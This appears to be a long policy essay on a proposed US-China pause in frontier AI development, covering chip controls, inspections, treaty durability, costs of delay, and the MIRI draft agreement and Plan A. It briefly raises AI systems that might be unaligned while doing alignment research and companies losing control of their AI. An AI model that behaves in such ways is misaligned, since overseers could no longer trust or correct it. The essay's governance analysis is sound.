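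The rule could hurt Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A licensing rule may not cut off all access, so this estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

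In principle, controls like these could make China more willing to pause. If, in the example, they cut China's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, racing at a 5% risk would be worth only 1.4 to China, and it would accept a pause that froze the American lead. This is roughly Bessent's view that China talks because America is ahead. But if the controls also made America 95% sure of winning, racing would be worth about 8.5 to America, and it would reject even that pause.

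The controls also reduce trust. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe in American safety proposals while America keeps tightening restrictions. Some believe the United States tends to ask for guardrails when its lead is small and apply pressure when its lead is large. If American chips become harder to rent, Chinese companies will also buy more from Huawei, whose past sales would be the hardest for foreign auditors to check.

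America could sell China better chips in return for Chinese limits on training. Roytburg writes that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Singer thinks America should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He is right if China offers only a promise to test its models more carefully, since it would keep the chips even if it broke the promise. The trade would be less risky if the chips went into data centers that American inspectors could monitor, though China would still have the chips if the deal collapsed.

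### Whether Washington would accept inspectors and keep its word

A mutual pause would put Chinese inspectors, or at least their equipment, in American data centers. One Astral Codex Ten reader put the odds of the US military voluntarily submitting to inspection by Chinese agents at "vanishingly close to zero". That may be too pessimistic, since Soviet inspectors once lived in Utah. But an administration that rejects global rules for AI in principle would have to change its position substantially before it agreed to inspections.

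According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would become a way to spy on their companies, and Beijing would probably find any deep inspection of models and code unacceptable. Monitoring that gives inspectors only an agreed report might avoid these objections, if it works.

The same reader suggested that each government might want to cheat more than it wants to catch the other cheating, so the two might deliberately negotiate weak inspections and keep developing AI in secret. Another reader thought that even a sham treaty would slow AI down, because companies could no longer make money from better models or improve them by releasing them to the public. The first replied that safety researchers would then be stuck studying old public models while militaries and intelligence agencies built new ones. On that view, a bad treaty could be worse than none, which is a good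 argument for agreeing on inspections before announcing a pause.

Even a sincere American president could not guarantee that later presidents would keep to a pause. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, and the next president can drop a deal made without them. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese observers worry that China could make real concessions and a later Congress or president could then use the arrangement to accuse China of breaking the rules.

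Americans have similar doubts about China. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Both countries therefore have reason to want a pause that doesn't depend on good faith and that carries serious consequences for leaving.

American voters might not oppose an agreement. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position, and the question didn't mention China. Nobody seems to have published a poll of Americans with separate questions about pausing with China and pausing alone. Such a poll would be cheap, and it would show whether the public distinguishes between the two, which the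 Opponent fails to do.

Kokotajlo's team put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. He gave the interview in late July, before the September talks. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government constantly calling their counterparts in the other, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War, when their countries distrusted each other but had a common enemy. So far the two governments have a hotline and a series of meetings, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

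## What an agreement would cost and how it would end

Suppose Washington and Beijing did agree to pause. On 28 March 2026, three days after Alexander published his dialogue, an economics blog reposted five questions from Dean Ball about what would happen next. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI, and in May he discussed government vetting of new models with two Lawfare editors on a podcast, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026). He later became head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. Unlike Alexander's Opponent, he takes a US-China agreement as his starting point. His questions, from Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, are roughly these:

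1. What specific goal would end the pause, who would judge whether the world had reached it, and what if the two countries disagreed?
2. Would America need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centers or AI labs in other countries?
3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers so that they couldn't go and work on AI elsewhere?
4. What should supporters make of the fact that autocracies commonly do both?
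5. Does all this mean that every country has to sign, or at least every country that could host large data centers?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft agreement before Ball asked his questions, and the AI Futures Project published Plan A three months afterwards. Together the two documents answer most of what he asked, though he might object to the answers.

### Money and people

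The institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would mostly control goods rather than money. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement. An American could still send money to such a country, but it wouldn't buy much, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each government would also have to stop people under its authority from funding banned research abroad. The draft has no general limit on foreign investment. Plan A also works by controlling chips, and Alexander doesn't discuss investors in his summary of it.

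America already has a narrow rule of the kind Ball was worried about. Since January 2025, the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips and AI. Extending that rule to more countries would inconvenience investors, but it would fall far short of controlling everyone's savings.

People are harder to control than chips, because a researcher can carry an idea across a border in their head. Scher and colleagues would have the officials who interview researchers also track where those researchers work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Their draft contains no provision for taking away passports. It would help whistleblowers travel by requiring members to offer them asylum and safe passage.

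A researcher who emigrated to a country outside the agreement would arrive without chips, which limits the damage as long as training needs a lot of compute. Governments could also pay people to stay. In the 1990s an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, half the price of a $10 billion data center.

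Some researchers would turn the money down. America could then impose a rule like the one from October 2022, when the Commerce Department barred Americans, wherever they lived, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Those Americans kept their passports but risked prosecution for breaking the rule. A similar rule for researchers would probably answer Ball's question about travel, although the government would still be telling some scientists what they may work on.

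### Whether it would mean a surveillance state

After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that America already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Drug factories register with the government and let inspectors in. Pharmacies have to prove they are secure, and they record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can read.

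Alexander, who prescribes these drugs, admits that the system is infuriating and sometimes causes shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and the rules haven't turned America into a dictatorship. He guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance, and raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, which would cancel a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

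The comparison works well for privacy and, if anything, understates Alexander's case, because the medicine database contains patients' names and a chip register would mostly contain company names. It works less well for national independence, because no foreign government can shut down an American Xanax factory, but Plan A would eventually let China halt the chips in American data centers.

In *AI #161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz agreed that governments could check compute "without major intrusions on other freedoms", because the supply chain is so expensive and visible. He added that better technology would make the checks less disruptive.

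Both men were defending checks on chips, but Scher and colleagues would also ban research. Interviewing scientists about their ideas is much closer to what people mean by a surveillance state than checking chips is. The draft would also ban work on more efficient AI chips, so chip prices would no longer fall fast enough to hide the cost of regulation.

Scher and colleagues don't like banning research either, but they think allowing it would be worse. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, their limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings would have to shrink within four years to a fifth of a chip, about the power of a good gaming computer. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Unless the pause is short, the choice may be between monitoring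 a few thousand specialists and eventually monitoring everyone.

They concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the agreement, but reply that without it, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't will compare the inspections with ordinary life and prefer the latter.

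Alexander also pointed out that AI companies already monitor their users. In February a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's conversations with ChatGPT to the police. Plan A, by contrast, calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI. This is hard to reconcile with the proposed network taps, which require the data center's operator to keep its data until inspectors have taken their samples. The operator might therefore have to keep user data briefly and delete it soon after the sampling.

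### The ban on new open-weight models

Alexander concedes one loss of freedom. Some companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. Under Plan A, big companies would have to stop training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

The argument for banning open-weight models is that a company can add safeguards to a model it runs itself but can't enforce them on a model that anyone can download. Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's most capable hacking models within 6 to 12 months. He doubted that much would be lost under a ban, because companies may stop giving models away anyway. A recent open-weight model cost over $100 million to train, and he wondered who would give one away if training cost $10 billion by 2030.

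People value open-weight models partly because no government or company can take them away. Plan A is meant to protect that independence by making companies publish their research, so that anyone with enough compute could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

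Alexander is less hopeful. He worries that "a less-idealistic government" could pass the ban, which concentrates power, without the requirement to publish, which spreads it. He also thinks America could order foreign companies to block American users, and that they would obey. This is probably the best objection to Plan A as a whole, and it comes from someone who helped write it. Governments would be choosing from a long list of measures, and they are most likely to choose the ones that give them power.

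### Which countries would have to sign

Ball suggested that Vanuatu could probably be left out of an agreement. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, because they think if only America and China stopped, the next country would reach today's frontier in a couple of years. But they would start with those two and expect access to chips and the threat of sanctions to persuade the others to join. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centers of a country trying to build superintelligence.

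In his summary of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is more relaxed about other countries, writing that they can't do much with AI on their own and that including them is "a nice gesture". They would follow the rules without really having a vote and get data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return.

A few of them would have a much stronger position. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the Netherlands has ASML, and two or three companies, most of them South Korean, dominate the market in specialised memory. An agreement wouldn't work without these places. Taiwan's role is especially delicate because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Taiwan isn't a party but follows the treaty and accepts international inspections.

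For everyone else, the main drawback is that two governments would set the limits on a technology everyone uses. India or France might well accept that in an emergency, but would probably find it harder to accept for 20 years.

### What people would go without

Scher and colleagues would allow today's models and also specialised AI for uses such as medicine, drug discovery and self-driving cars, sometimes even when its training exceeds the limit. The world would give up more capable general-purpose AI, and whatever that AI might have invented, for as long as the halt lasted, which they accept could be decades.

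Plan A is meant to give up much less. Under its rising ceiling, companies would keep releasing better models through the early 2030s. They would then stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of those models to work.

The AI Futures Project assumes that this would produce economic growth of tens or even hundreds of percent a year, compared with the American economy's normal 2 or 3%. In its scenario, the American government pays each citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. These figures are assumptions in a story where America makes only good decisions, and Alexander calls that part a "pleasant fantasy".

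If the growth assumption is even partly right, though, a complete halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, a halt that delayed it by ten years would lead to an extra 60 million deaths, about 0.7% of everyone alive. If we count only people alive now, the halt would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold would rise to about 3.7 points.

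Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more could easily accept a halt under either figure, provided it removed much of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject the halt in the second case, and accept it in the first only if it would be very effective. The losses from delay are therefore a serious argument against a long halt, but mainly for people who already think AI is fairly safe.

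### Who would decide that it was over

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt they propose. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and there would need to be an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

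The draft doesn't provide the specific metric that Ball asked for. It doesn't give a number of years or specify whose consensus would count, and it leaves the details open to debate. It is much clearer about who decides. America and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which could change the rules only if both agreed, so the halt would continue if America thought the danger had passed and China didn't.

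Plan A would probably work the same way, because the two countries have to raise the ceiling at the same time. Alexander's summary doesn't explain what would happen if only one wanted to. In both plans, then, the decision would belong to whichever government was more cautious, or pretended to be because it gained more from the delay.

Plan A would also end much more strangely than an ordinary treaty. Around 2040, once everyone is "very certain" that the AIs are aligned, the governments would give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, to stop people from wrecking the arrangement. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch the missiles. People who doubt that such certainty is possible may find this more frightening than the pause.

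The two plans also differ on how researchers would get that far. Plan A would use its expert-level AIs to do alignment research inside heavily guarded data centers. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated research an "irresponsible gamble", because the AIs doing it might not be aligned themselves. But *AI pause will likely backfire*, a contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, argued that a pause would make alignment research worse by forcing researchers to test their ideas only on old models. If that is right, halting development until alignment is solved could delay the solution.

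### A pause that collapses

Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He points to New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which "barely made it two years". Other agreements lasted much longer.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Ended after Japan gave notice |
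| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | Still in force, though North Korea left |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988–2019 | America withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Expired after Russia's suspension |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | America withdrew |

Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break* cites the missile treaty as evidence that such agreements are fragile without trust. That seems too harsh, since the treaty lasted 31 years between countries that had never trusted each other. Most supporters of an AI pause would be satisfied if it lasted that long.

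Still, most of the agreements that limited great powers' own weapons lasted about 15 years, which matters for how long a pause can sensibly be. One Plan A team member estimated a 50% chance that the deal would fail by 2040. If the deal starts in 2029 and the risk is the same every year, that is about a 6% chance of failure each year. A five-year pause would have a 73% chance of surviving to its end, a 20-year pause 28%, and a 30-year pause 15%.

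Plan A would delay fewer benefits than a complete halt, but its collapse would be more dangerous. If it broke down in 2036, both countries would have AIs as good as the best human researchers and far more chips than today, so they could race to superintelligence very quickly. If a complete halt broke down that year, they would have roughly today's models. Scher and colleagues would also let the council limit chip production, so that nobody could stockpile chips and then leave.

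### A pause that never lifts

*AI pause will likely backfire* raises the opposite worry, that a pause could lead to permanent global tyranny, and refers readers to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite pause*. An endless pause could be a disaster even without tyranny. Alexander argues that as alignment improves, the danger from AI falls, while the cumulative risk from things AI might prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keeps growing. He thinks the right delay is "decades and not centuries".

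Past restrictions on technology have sometimes been temporary and sometimes lasted for decades. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some kinds of genetic engineering. The following year they replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines, which governments later relaxed as the work proved safer than people had feared. But America banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in place half a century later.

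There are good reasons to expect AI to be more like genetic engineering. Companies and governments would have an enormous amount to gain from resuming development, far more than anyone stood to gain from faster flights, and either superpower could leave the agreement. But biologists could relax their rules because they had done the experiments and seen that nothing terrible happened. Nobody can safely do that with superintelligence, so a cautious government might never see evidence that satisfied it.

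Protecting a pause against one of these failures makes the other more likely. Under the institute's draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. These terms would discourage a country from leaving on a whim, but they would also make it hard for a country to leave when it had good reason to think the danger was over. The draft includes a review every three years, but that wouldn't help much if one government could block every change. A better compromise might be a pause that expires after a fixed time unless both countries renew it, as New START did, although a government that wanted to race would then only have to wait for the pause to expire.

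### Looking before banning

Governments could start with a lighter measure than a halt by requiring AI companies to show their research to outsiders. In Plan A's extreme version of this, everyone could see almost anything that a company's own researchers can see, such as training code and designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. The finished weights and customers' data would stay secret. If outsiders saw something that frightened them, the governments could discuss it and perhaps ban it.

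Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains why full transparency would help. The author had just spent months preparing a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could remove anything from the published answers. A friend compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anybody knew of any unlocked doors. With full transparency, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could point out anyone who broke the rules.

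Full transparency is lighter than a halt only in that it bans nothing in advance. The author calls it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world and give China a large part of America's lead. The realistic fallback is to have outside auditors work inside the companies and see much more than METR could. One country could start this alone without slowing its companies much.

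Auditing would give governments some of the evidence they would need to decide when to start a pause, though it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence. Ball's question about ending a pause is very hard to answer without auditing.
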